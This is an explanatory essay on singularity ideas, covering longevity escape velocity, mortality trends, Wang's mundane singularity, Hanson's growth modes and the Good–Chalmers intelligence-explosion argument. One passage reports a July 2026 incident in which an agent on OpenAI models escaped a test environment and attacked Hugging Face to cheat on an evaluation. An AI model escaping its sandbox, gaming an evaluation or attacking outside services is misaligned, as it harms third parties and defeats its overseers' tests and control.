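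He and the programmer Chris Phoenix calculated that the treatments' power would at first have to double roughly every 40 years, where "doubling" means halving the damage that nobody can yet repair. This is about 1.7 percent a year, but it measures something different from a 10 percent yearly fall in death rates, so the lower figure doesn't mean the task is easier. The required rate applies only once doctors have treatments that give middle-aged people another 20 or 30 healthy years.

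De Grey argued that the required pace of improvement would fall once longevity escape velocity was reached. In 2009 he named that moment the "Methuselarity", a play on Methuselah and the singularity. As a simple model, suppose damage builds up at a constant rate and the body can tolerate 50 years' worth of it. Someone aged 100 then needs treatments that can repair half of all the damage so far, rising to three-quarters at 200 and seven-eighths at 400. The unrepairable share has to halve each time, but researchers have 100 years for the first halving and 200 for the next. The treatments therefore have to improve at a yearly rate of one divided by the patient's age, which is 1 percent at 100, half a percent at 200 and a tenth of a percent at 1,000.

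The Methuselarity differs most from a singularity in that progress can slow down and still defeat ageing in this model, whereas a singularity needs progress to speed up or at least keep compounding. On the earlier growth curve with p = 0.5, technology is improving by only 1.4 percent a year after a century, but by then a patient who was 100 at the start needs only half a percent a year. Researchers can also build up a lead, since only their average pace has to stay above the requirement. According to The New Atlantis, de Grey told his 2009 audience that the hardest part would be over once average lifespans passed today's maximum of about 120.

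The weak point is the assumption that damage arrives at a constant rate. S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher at the University of Illinois at Chicago, disagrees with it. In Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, he compares ageing to a game of Whac-a-Mole in which each mole is a disease, and longer lives bring "more moles", faster. De Grey concedes part of this, because he expects that fixing the known kinds of damage will uncover others that nobody currently lives long enough to die from. If those new kinds appear faster and faster, the required pace of improvement rises with age and there is no Methuselarity. De Grey might be right that the required pace falls, but there is no direct evidence for this because nobody has lived long enough for researchers to check.

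### Which would change more

De Grey has changed how he ranks the Methuselarity against the singularity. At a 2006 conference on the singularity, in the talk published as *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (2007), he called longevity escape velocity "rather less dramatic" than the singularity and much more likely. By 2009 he treated self-improving AI, molecular machines and the defeat of ageing as equals, any of which could prove decisive. He also argued that people who had stopped ageing would not need to upload their minds to computers, because "squishy stuff will be fine".

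Few changes would matter more to an individual than not growing old. De Grey expects retirement benefits to disappear because there would be no frail people to receive them, and he thinks people would be much more careful about accidents if they had centuries of life to lose. But most of these effects could appear only gradually, as people lived through the extra years. A healthy 40-year-old would notice almost nothing in the year after the Methuselarity, and the first 1,000-year-old would still be most of a millennium away. De Grey thinks the social shock would come earlier, when the public first believes that the treatments are on their way, but people would then be reacting to news rather than to a sudden change in technology.

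A singularity of Vinge's kind would change all of science, including medicine, so it might well bring about the Methuselarity. Longer lives would do much less to bring about superhuman machines. The futurist Michael Anissimov, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Radical Life Extension and the Singularity*, says that life extension has "very little, if anything" to do with the singularity. That seems right about life extension, but it understates what the singularity could do for medicine. De Grey's 2006 ranking is therefore the better one on breadth of change.

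### Where the rocket comparison fails

A spacecraft that reaches escape velocity can switch off its engine. Gravity keeps pulling, but it weakens with distance and never brings the craft back. Medicine, however, would always have to continue both treatment and research. If treatment stopped, a 300-year-old with the body of a 40-year-old would age at the ordinary pace and die a few decades later. If treatment continued but research stopped, the damage that nobody could yet repair would keep building up, and the patient would still die, though later than without treatment.

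De Grey compares the process to jumping off a cliff wearing a jet-pack, turning up the power while falling, and pulling out of the dive. This analogy is more accurate than the name he chose, because a jet-pack has to keep running. In 2004 he wrote that there would be "no going back" after the threshold because research would be intense forever afterwards. That is a prediction about what people will do, whereas a spacecraft's escape follows from the laws of physics.

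People sometimes stop improving a technology. De Grey often compares longevity research with aviation, where engineers failed for centuries and then improved their machines smoothly once the Wright brothers had flown. Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic 24 years after the first powered flight, the first commercial jet came 22 years after that, and Concorde another 20. De Grey says that progress then stalled because people couldn't be bothered to go further, and that nobody would feel this way about their own survival. He is probably right about the motive, but Concorde last flew in 2003, and no airline offered supersonic flights for the next two decades. A society can lose an expensive technology, and war or economic collapse could interrupt medical treatment however much people wanted it.

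A critique of SENS hosted by BreakerMag goes further, calling the metaphor misleading because ageing has no equivalent of gravity. The 10 percent yearly rise in risk is an equivalent, though it may not weaken with distance as gravity does. De Grey's falling requirement would supply that weakening. The critique proposes diminishing returns as the better model, with each advance against ageing harder to achieve than the one before. De Grey's model also has diminishing returns, since the easy damage is repaired first. The two sides disagree over whether each advance provides enough extra time to make up for the greater difficulty of the next.

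### Kurzweil's date and Amodei's condition

Kurzweil has given several dates for longevity escape velocity. He said 2029 in Bessemer's 2024 conversation, and between 2029 and 2035 on Science Friday a few months later. A passage published by Fortune says that "the most diligent and informed people" will reach it around 2030. MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reports roughly 2032, a date Business Today (2026) repeated in June.

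He expects AI to speed up medical progress enough to outpace ageing. His examples include AlphaFold 2, the system that predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins, and simulated trials that would replace tests on human patients. Drugs and better nutrition would keep people alive through the 2020s. Medical robots small enough to work inside the bloodstream would then largely overcome ageing by the end of the 2030s.

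The yearly gain would have to grow by between 10 and 25 percent every year from 2024 to rise from four months to twelve by some date between 2029 and 2035. Kurzweil justifies this by saying medical progress is exponential, but his evidence is mostly about computers. His favourite medical example is Moderna's covid vaccine, which he says took two days to design and ten months to reach the public. Faster computers can shorten the two days of design but don't do much for the ten months that followed. A trial of an ageing treatment needs far longer, because researchers have to wait to see whether people stay healthy.

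Kurzweil's forecast from about 2001 had already been wrong about this threshold. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he said in 2009 that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024, but it could not. The Fortune version would be hard to check even if it were true, because diligent and informed people already live longer than average, and further gains among them would hardly show up in national death rates.

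Amodei is more careful in his 2024 essay, also called *Machines of Loving Grace*, about what powerful AI could do for the world. In the passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*, he says that once human lifespan is 150 "we may be able to reach 'escape velocity'", so that most people alive today could live as long as they want. He adds that there is no guarantee this is biologically possible. His forecast depends on first roughly doubling today's lifespan.

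To support that first step, Amodei points out that some turtles live for 200 years. One could reply with a point from the critique hosted by BreakerMag, that humans are already the longest-lived warm-blooded animals on land. Bowhead whales are warm-blooded and appear to live more than 200 years, so warm blood can't be the obstacle. But whales and turtles evolved those lifespans over millions of years, and the fact that their bodies can last that long doesn't show that doctors could make a human body do the same.

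*Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, published in June 2026, gives a more direct estimate. It models people who age only because random mutations accumulate in their cells, and estimates that half of them would die by an age between 146 and 194. The calculation assumes that nobody replaces organs or slows the mutations, so "upper bound" is too strong if doctors could do either. In de Grey's terms, mutations are difficult damage. The estimate suggests that reaching Amodei's figure of 150 would require overcoming nearly every other cause of ageing, and that living much longer would require overcoming mutations too.

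### What death rates have done so far

*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison with the 10 percent threshold. It uses death records from 1992 to 2019 for 450 regions in 13 western European countries, home to about 400 million people. In the 2010s, the chance of dying between the ages of 55 and 74 fell by 1.2 percent a year for men and 0.7 percent for women. Between 75 and 84, it fell by 1.4 percent a year for both. The fastest improvement was 2.4 percent a year, for men between 35 and 54. Progress would have to be four to fourteen times as fast to reach de Grey's threshold.

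The rise in life expectancy was also slowing. From 1992 to the mid-2000s, life expectancy at birth rose by about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–19 the gains had fallen to 55 and 35 days. Kurzweil's starting figure of four months, or about 120 days, was more than twice the 2018–19 European gain for men and more than three times the gain for women. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* (2025) found the same slowdown after 2011 in every country it covered except Norway, as progress against heart disease and cancer weakened and body weights rose.

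Olshansky reads this kind of slowdown as a sign that human bodies are nearing their limits. In 1990 he predicted that average life expectancy was very unlikely to pass 85. In 2024 he and his colleagues tested the idea on three decades of data from the eight longest-lived countries, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Gains had slowed everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. Even in Hong Kong, the longest-lived population, they expect only 12.8 percent of girls and 4.4 percent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100.

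These countries fell short of the twentieth century's pace, which was about three extra years of life per decade. Escape velocity, by Kurzweil's test, would require ten years per decade. Olshansky's team also calculated that if the old pace had continued, 6 percent of Japanese women would live to 150. He said they hoped readers would find this ridiculous. The figure is certainly strange, but that isn't evidence against it, and de Grey would regard it as a modest beginning.

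The regional data make a biological ceiling look less likely as the main cause of the slowdown, because a ceiling should slow gains in the longest-lived places first. Bonnet and colleagues found that gains in the leading regions, which by the end of the study period included northern Italy, Switzerland and parts of Spain, held fairly steady at around two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. Gains slowed most in the regions that were already behind, where smoking, drinking and the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis are more plausible explanations than a biological limit. Western Europe could therefore probably do better with the medicine it already has, but even if every region matched the leaders, life expectancy would rise by only about a fifth of a year or less per year.

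Andrade and colleagues used six methods to forecast life expectancy by birth year, rather than calendar year, for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. For people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the country where it was highest rose by about 0.46 years with each birth year. The forecast rise for the later group is 0.22 to 0.29 years, a slowdown of 37 to 52 percent. At the earlier pace, people born in 1980 would have been the first to live to 100 on average, but in the forecasts no birth year through 2000 reaches that average.

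More than half of the slowdown comes from children under five. So few of them now die in rich countries that hardly any gain remains. This part of the slowdown has already happened, so it doesn't depend on future medical progress. In Switzerland, doubling the forecast pace of improvement at every age would raise the gain from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the 0.52 of the early twentieth century. Any future gain on that earlier scale has to come from older people, whose death rates have always been the hardest to reduce.

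These studies can't show that escape velocity is impossible, because they all measure or extrapolate from the results of ordinary medicine. Olshansky makes an exception for new technologies that address ageing directly, which are what de Grey proposes to build. The dispute is over whether anyone can build them, and so far nobody has. *Translating Geroscience Into Clinical Practice*, a review published in October 2026, concludes that no drug has yet been proven to extend healthy life in humans, and that measurements of "biological age" can't replace evidence that people stay well for longer.

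De Grey had proposed an earlier milestone, in which scientists would take mice that had lived two-thirds of a normal lifespan and treble the time they had left. In 2004 he thought this was likely within ten years, given perhaps $100 million a year in funding, and he expected the announcement to cause "pandemonium". No such announcement had come by 2014. For people, he gave even odds in 2006 of reaching longevity escape velocity within 25 or 30 years (by 2031 or 2036), but said that unexpected obstacles could easily stretch it to a hundred.

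## The mundane singularity, or great change without superhuman AI

Longevity escape velocity depends on treatments that nobody has yet built. Brian Wang, on his blog Next Big Future, asked how much people could achieve with less speculative inventions. Many critics doubted the singularity because they doubted that anyone would ever build AGI or molecular nanotechnology. Wang concluded that most of the promised benefit could still arrive if they were right, and he called that outcome the mundane singularity.

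Wang thinks AGI is achievable. He offers the mundane singularity as a reply to sceptics, not as a forecast that AI will fail, and a person could believe in it while expecting an intelligence explosion. He assumes that each technology will take a normal time to spread. The gain comes from many technologies maturing over the same few decades, so none has to be transformative on its own. Vinge would not call the result a singularity, because nothing in it is smarter than people.

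### Nine benefits and eighteen ways to reach them

Wang began with nine things that enthusiasts expect from a singularity:

- economic abundance
- radical life extension
- physical and cognitive enhancement
- robots that work in the bloodstream
- supermaterials
- open access to space
- an end to pollution
- much more powerful computers
- devices that change shape to suit the task, such as "utility fog", a proposed swarm of tiny linked robots

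Some of these are odd things to call mundane. People usually imagine utility fog and bloodstream robots as products of advanced nanotechnology, so Wang's argument depends on engineers achieving something similar with cruder methods. The nine also differ in how easy they are to check. Economists can measure abundance, at least roughly, but "enhancement" could mean anything from spectacles to a second brain.

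A later list names 18 technologies and policies that could deliver the benefits. Grouped by what they do, they look like this:

| Purpose | Entries on Wang's list |
|---|---|
| Supplying and saving energy | mass-produced nuclear reactors and fusion; better grids, superconductors and other ways to cut waste |
| Making and building things | 3D printing; robotics; supermaterials; factory-built skyscrapers |
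| Moving and gathering people | self-driving cars and planes; megacities; spaceflight |
| Computing and communicating | quantum, optical and brain-inspired chips; new electronic components such as memristors; very fast broadband; sensors everywhere; powerful phones and wearable machines |
| Improving health | better medicine and public health; synthetic biology |
| Improving institutions | pro-growth policies; better education and faster innovation |

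The policies matter more than you would expect from their two entries. A government can adopt a good policy without inventing anything, and megacities and factory-built towers depend on planning rules at least as much as on engineering. Fusion and quantum computers are much less certain, and Wang labelled the unusual chips "not so mundane".

### What the 2008 targets require

In 2008 Wang set numerical targets for some of the benefits. He wanted an income of $250,000 per person, and 100,000 kilowatt-hours of energy per person per year for 10 billion people.

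If the income target covers the same 10 billion people, world output has to reach $2.5 quadrillion a year. The IMF puts world output in 2026 at about $224 trillion, adjusted for price differences between countries. The target is 11 times that, or about 3.5 doublings. American prices have risen by roughly half since 2008, so if Wang meant 2008 dollars, the target is about 17 times today's output, or 4.1 doublings. At one doubling every 25 years, the world would get there in the 2110s or 2120s.

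Much of that growth would not require anything new. Output per person in the United States is already about $95,000. Raising 10 billion people to that level would multiply world output by 4.2, which is 2.1 of the 3.5 doublings. The other 1.4 doublings would raise output per person from $95,000 to $250,000. Reaching that income would be an extraordinary change for most of the world, but a rich country like the United States could do it in about 49 years with ordinary growth of 2 percent a year per person.

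The energy target comes to a million terawatt-hours a year, five or six times what the world now uses in all forms and somewhat more per person than Americans use. Because energy would grow less than income, each unit of energy would have to support two or three times as much output as it does today. If Wang meant electricity alone, the increase would be about thirtyfold, and the target would be much harder to reach than the income target.

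### Counting extra doublings

Wang later proposed a way to measure a mundane singularity. He treated one doubling of the world economy every 25 years as normal and counted the doublings beyond that. One extra doubling is level 1, two are level 2, and three are level 3.

Output would normally double about once in the 27 years from 2023 to 2050. At level n, it therefore grows by a factor of 2^(n + 1), or 2^((n + 1)/27) − 1 per year. The last column of the table shows 2050 output per person at 2021 prices, assuming a population of 10 billion.

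| | Output in 2050 compared with 2023 | Growth per year | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra doubling | 2 times | 2.6 percent | $34,000 |
| Level 1 | 4 times | 5.3 percent | $67,000 |
| Level 2 | 8 times | 8.0 percent | $135,000 |
| Level 3 | 16 times | 10.8 percent | $270,000 |

Reaching Level 3 by 2050 would roughly meet the income target of 2008, but the world is not on course for any of the levels. The world economy grew by 3.5 percent in 2025 and is forecast to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, according to the IMF figures in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). At 3.4 percent a year, output in 2050 would be about two and a half times that of 2023.

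The measure is simple and hard to manipulate, but it reflects only one of the nine benefits well. If medicine let people live to 150 in good health while the economy grew at its usual pace, the level would still be zero, even though most people would think the world had changed enormously.

### A scale more than a threshold

China's economy grew by a little under 10 percent a year for three decades after 1978, and its output rose about sixteenfold. That is close to level 3. Chinese firms could adopt machinery and methods that richer countries had already developed, and hundreds of millions of people moved from farms to more productive work, so the growth can be explained without a singularity. Output per person is still only about a third of the American level. Growth has slowed as the easier gains have run out, and SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent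 in 2026* gives 5 percent for 2025, 4.5 percent for 2026 and 4 percent for 2027.

The world as a whole has probably come close to level 1 already. The economic historian Brad De Long estimates that world output roughly quadrupled between 1950 and 1977, which is also 27 years. Other historical series show somewhat slower growth, but all show a long boom. Europe and Japan rebuilt, and cars, refrigerators and antibiotics spread to hundreds of millions of people. Economic historians call this period a golden age rather than a singularity.

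Catching up could produce level 1 again. At that level, the average person in 2050 would produce a little less than the average American does now, so the world could in principle get there by copying. But the copying would have to be far more widespread than it is. The IMF calculated in October 2026 that 32 countries accounted for 95 percent of global growth, down from 54 in April.

The growth needed to reach each level also depends on the period. Four doublings are normal over a century, so level 1 requires five. Growth of 3.5 percent a year, the world economy's rate in 2025, is enough for that. Predicting that the world will reach level 1 by 2050 is therefore bold, while predicting it by 2125 is almost routine.

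Wang's yardstick is thus a scale, and nothing in particular changes between growth of 5 percent and 5.3 percent a year. A stricter test would look only at the richest countries, which have nobody to copy. The IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027. If it grew by 5.3 percent a year for 27 years, new technology would have to be the main cause, and that would be much better evidence for a mundane singularity than the same growth worldwide.

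### Hanson's growth modes

A real threshold would be a lasting jump in the growth rate itself, like the ones that Robin Hanson sees in economic history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Each of his "modes" is a way of running an economy, with its own steady growth rate. To join an old mode with output x to a new one with output y, he used this formula:

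C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

C is total output, and a controls how abrupt the change is. When a is 1, the two outputs add up. A larger value makes the change sharper, and a value close to zero makes it very slow. Hanson's best fit for the change from hunting to farming is 2.4, which makes sense because hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour. For the change from farming to industry it is 0.094. Farming and industry helped each other, because better farms freed workers for factories and factories supplied better tools to farms.

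Hanson's fit gives a doubling time of 6.3 years for industry, which nobody has observed. World output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and he explained the gap by saying that the slow change to industry was only about half complete.

That explanation can be tested. In Hanson's formula, the growth rate at any moment is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the weights are equal at the halfway point, which his fit puts in 2020. Farming's rate is below 0.1 percent a year and industry's is 11.6 percent, so the world economy should have been growing by between 5 and 6 percent a year around 2020, and speeding up. It grew by an average of 3.4 percent a year between 2000 and 2025, more slowly than in the 1960s. His alternative, a plain sum of four exponentials, ends with a steady doubling every 15 years, which was also too fast, though by less.

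Hanson ran a similar check by fitting both models to data from before 1900 and using them to predict twentieth-century growth in world output. Actual output rose 37-fold. The plain sum predicted 35-fold, while the version he prefers predicted 22-fold because it placed the halfway point around 2060.

Hanson's forecast for the next mode assumes that the jump to it will resemble earlier ones. In his preferred version, each past change cut the doubling time by a factor of roughly 150 to 250, and another cut of that size would take it from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The date is much less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120. In the 2000 revision, Hanson found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within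 a century. In another version of the abstract, he wrote only that the history "weakly suggests" this, which better describes a pattern with two or three examples.

The early figures are also weak. De Long derived ancient output from ancient population, and Hanson relied on just two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC. David Roodman, who wrote about his later model of long-run growth for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, acknowledges that readers may wonder how anyone knows how many people were alive in 5000 BC, let alone what they produced. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats as undisputed only that the period since the Industrial Revolution is far shorter than earlier phases and has had far faster growth. Either continuous acceleration or a new growth mode could have produced that pattern.

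Even so, the Industrial Revolution is Wang's best precedent. Growth became about 60 times as fast without any superhuman intelligence. But the change took a couple of centuries, while Wang allows 27 years for his levels.

### Could ordinary inventions start a new mode?

Hanson doubts that inventions like most of those on Wang's list could bring about such great change. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he argues that the world economy has so many parts that even a spectacular improvement in one barely changes the total. Growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, and no single technology visibly changed it. That half-century brought jet travel, the contraceptive pill, high-yield crops, the microchip and the web, which together are about as impressive as Wang's 18 entries.

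This is because most industries are small. Energy, transport, construction, farming, mining and communications each make up only a few percent of a rich economy. Hanson says that even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was less than 10 percent of American output. This surprisingly supports Wang's view, because it implies that the world would lose little growth without molecular nanotechnology.

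It weakens the case for the rest of the list, though. Suppose the industries Wang wants to transform make up 30 percent of a rich economy, and all their products become free. The people and money they employed could move to the other 70 percent, and output would rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43, which is about half a doubling. This calculation understates the gain in poor countries, where farming and basic industry are much larger parts of the economy. It also leaves out new products that free energy or transport would make possible. Those could be worth a great deal, but they would have to be worth several times the whole existing economy to bring a rich country to level 3.

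Labour is the exception, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Hanson expects the next growth mode to come from machines that can do most human work. Factories could make these machines much faster than parents and schools can raise human workers, and the machines would cost less as computers got cheaper. Faster growth would provide more money and users for further improvements in computing. He stresses that the machines would only need to match people at most important mental tasks, not surpass them.

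Of the technologies on Wang's list, robotics has the most potential to raise growth in rich countries. But robots that can do only a few jobs affect only a few industries, and robots that can do nearly all jobs need something close to AGI, which the mundane singularity is supposed to do without. Level 1 seems possible with narrow robots and a lot of catching up, but Level 3 by 2050 probably isn't.

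### Hall's yearly doubling

J. Storrs Hall, the computer scientist who proposed utility fog, made a forecast in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* that falls between Wang's and Hanson's. Hall also measures a singularity by the growth of the world economy, because he thinks greater intelligence matters only if it gets useful things done. He points out that a person with pencil and paper is already more intelligent, in this practical sense, than one without.

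Hall found Hanson's next jump hard to believe. If every jump multiplied the growth rate by about the same factor, the eras would get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a finite time. He therefore assumed that each jump would be smaller than the last. Farming had raised the growth rate about 250-fold and industry about 60-fold, roughly a fourfold drop, so he divided by four again to get 15. A 15-fold jump would cut the doubling time from 15 years to one year.

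Hall had another reason for expecting the economy to double yearly. From the eighteenth century, the number of scientific papers doubled about every 15 years, long before the world economy grew that fast. If the information technology of one era determines how fast the next era's economy grows, the next economy should double about every year, because computers and the internet were improving at close to that rate. He expected growth of 70 to 100 percent a year, after a transition lasting about a decade in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s.

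The agreement between the two arguments is less impressive than it looks, because the factor of four comes from a single pair of jumps and Hall chose scientific papers from many things that grew at different rates. Hanson reports that important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. Hall acknowledged this and called the comparison with papers "a shot in the dark".

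His forecast is most useful for showing how modest Wang's levels are. Level 3 means growing about four times as fast as normal, while Hall's jump is 15-fold and Hanson's would be between 60-fold and 250-fold. At level 3, the economy grows sixteenfold in 27 years. An economy that doubled every year would grow that much in four years.

### Mundane causes and mundane feelings

"Mundane" in Wang's phrase describes the causes of change, not the experience of living through it. Someone who was 20 in Shanghai in 1980 saw bicycles and ration coupons give way to skyscrapers and high-speed trains before reaching old age. Few people who lived through that change would call it mundane, even though all of its causes were ordinary.

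In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman describes nearly the opposite combination. He assumes that digital superintelligence is close and says that "the takeoff has started", yet expects living through it to feel "impressive but manageable". He predicts that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* takes the title to mean that the impact will be "big but manageable and even mundane", and notes that Altman is not a disinterested observer.

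The causes of change in Altman's essay are far from mundane. AI already helps researchers build better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He imagines people making the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, and those robots then running the mines, trucks and factories that produce more robots. He suggests that researchers might do a decade's work in a year or even a month. By 2035, the world might solve high-energy physics one year and start colonising space the next.

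Altman expects calm because people get used to things. They were amazed when AI could write a good paragraph, and soon asked when it would write a good novel. He says that in 2020, the AI of 2025 would have sounded crazier than his predictions for 2030 sound now, yet the years between felt fairly normal.

People do adapt, but this evidence comes from a period of much slower progress than Altman predicts. Someone who kept up with five years of chatbots might not keep up with a decade's worth of scientific progress every month. Altman also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, and he relies on rapidly growing wealth to make new policies affordable. People who lose their jobs before those policies arrive would have good reason to dispute the word "gentle". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) goes further in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, saying that things will go badly by default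 and that Altman's essay tries to persuade readers otherwise.

How the change feels is a poor guide to whether it has happened. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on an evaluation. Most people's daily lives went on as before. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. Here the models were still pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

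### Wang's turn to AI

By 2025 Wang was writing mainly about superhuman AI, which his earlier proposal had set aside. In *Now is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity*, Wang (2025) predicted "debatable" AGI that year, clear AGI in 2026 and clear superintelligence in 2027. He thought anyone who still denied superintelligence in 2028 or 2029 would be "in denial". A 2015 chart had shown computers matching the combined power of all human brains around 2050, and he moved that date to 2027 or 2028.

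Wang based his argument on computing power. Moore's law had given a thousandfold gain in 20 years, and the chips used for AI then gave about 15,000-fold in six. Wang believed that Elon Musk's company xAI was increasing its computing power by a factor of 11 to 15 every six to nine months, and he projected that this pace could last until 2030. He put the six-year gain at between 4 million and 200 million times, but his own rates imply even more, from 214 million times at the slowest to about 130 trillion at the fastest. No company could build chips, power stations and data centres at anything like the faster rate for six years, so the projection is a better guide to a brief burst of construction than to the rest of the decade.

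Wang always thought AGI was possible, so the change of subject does not contradict the earlier proposal, but it does make the mundane singularity harder to test. If world output quadruples by 2050 while AI designs the reactors, drives the cars and runs the drug trials, nobody will know how much growth the 18 entries would have produced without AI. The economic figures for 2026 already mix the effects of AI and the 18 entries, since the IMF credits investment in AI with helping to keep world growth above 3 percent during a war that pushed oil past $100 a barrel.

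## The intelligence explosion, and how the three thresholds differ

Wang set superhuman AI aside to answer sceptics, but it was the whole subject of I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). The paper opened with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building such a machine early. Good argued that much better machines would soon follow the first.

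### Good's argument in steps

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed this machine, so it is at most as good as the best machine people can design. Since it can design something better than that, it can design something better than itself.
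5. The same reasoning applies to its successor and to every successor after that, so machines leave human intelligence far behind.

Good left the fourth step unstated, and the philosopher David Chalmers supplied it in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out that condition when they quote him. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

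The steps follow logically, but they describe only what each machine could do. A machine's successor might be barely better, might take a century to design, or might be something nobody wants.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that a critic would have to say which part was wrong. He calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ if it is more intelligent than any person, and AI++ if it exceeds the cleverest person by about as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He then states three premises:

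1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. AI+ will follow within decades.
3. AI++ will follow within decades of that.

Each premise holds only if there is no "defeater", meaning anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage or a decision not to go ahead.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain appears to be a machine, which engineers could in principle copy. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who can plan should manage it much faster. In 2010 he gave better than even odds of human-level AI before 2100 but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, a forecast that now looks too cautious.

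He supports the second premise with the idea of an extendible method, one that engineers can easily improve to get more intelligent results. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't obviously extendible either, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, and it turned out to be the method that worked. Developers have improved it year after year, so this premise looks stronger than it did in 2010.

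The third premise is the most doubtful. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that any gain in intelligence brings at least as large a percentage gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence rises more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, every machine still designs something better than itself, as Good said it would, but the total gain never reaches 22 percent.

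The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised this objection in one of the 26 commentaries that Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). Chalmers replied that his argument already requires every step to be at least as large as the first, so shrinking steps don't make it invalid. He is right about the logic, but critics can still deny that the steps will stay that large.

Even with steady gains, the 49 generations would take 98 years if each took two years. Chalmers therefore combines the intelligence explosion with a "speed explosion", an idea that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. If each machine also thinks twice as fast as the one before, the first generation takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and all of them fit into four years. Physics rules out endless doubling, but even if speed stopped improving after ten doublings, the 49 generations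 would take only about four years and a month. This calculation assumes that design requires only thought. Any stage that has to wait for a factory or a long experiment would not shrink in the same way.

Some critics doubt that there is any single quantity called intelligence. Chalmers answers that the argument needs only an ability that amplifies itself and improves other abilities people care about, such as doing science. Programming could amplify itself, for example, because better programs could write still better ones. But if other abilities didn't improve with it, programming could explode while medicine and diplomacy stayed roughly where they were. Chalmers regards the strength of this connection as an open question. He thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is motivation, since people, or the machines themselves, might choose not to build the next generation.

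### Thorstad's doubts

The philosopher David Thorstad is willing to assume that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes what comes next. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that very little evidence supports the third premise. Chalmers had cited Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and still couldn't have done his work, so the case is weak evidence about intelligence. Both criticisms are correct, and they leave the proportionality thesis with almost no direct historical support.

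Thorstad also argues that predicting such growth requires extraordinary evidence. How much is needed depends on the prediction. He takes the usual model to be a hyperbolic curve, and cites a version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence becomes infinite after a year and a half. Chalmers's conclusion is much weaker, since a few dozen increases of 10 percent over some decades would satisfy it. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper argues that the prediction is also less extraordinary because humans are probably close to the least intelligent beings that could design anything smarter than themselves. That makes it likely that intelligence can go far beyond ours, though it doesn't show how fast machines could get there.

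Thorstad's other objections concern things that could slow the growth in intelligence. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, which leaves the harder ones whether people or machines do the fishing. Chalmers answers that modest gains in intelligence combined with large gains in speed would still have many of the effects of an explosion. In the discussion of Harris's summary, one commenter adds that standard growth models allow runaway growth despite diminishing returns if AI can do most kinds of work and extra output can pay for more AI. A defender of the paper replies that it treated diminishing returns only as one reason to demand a stronger argument, not as decisive. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of new discoveries.

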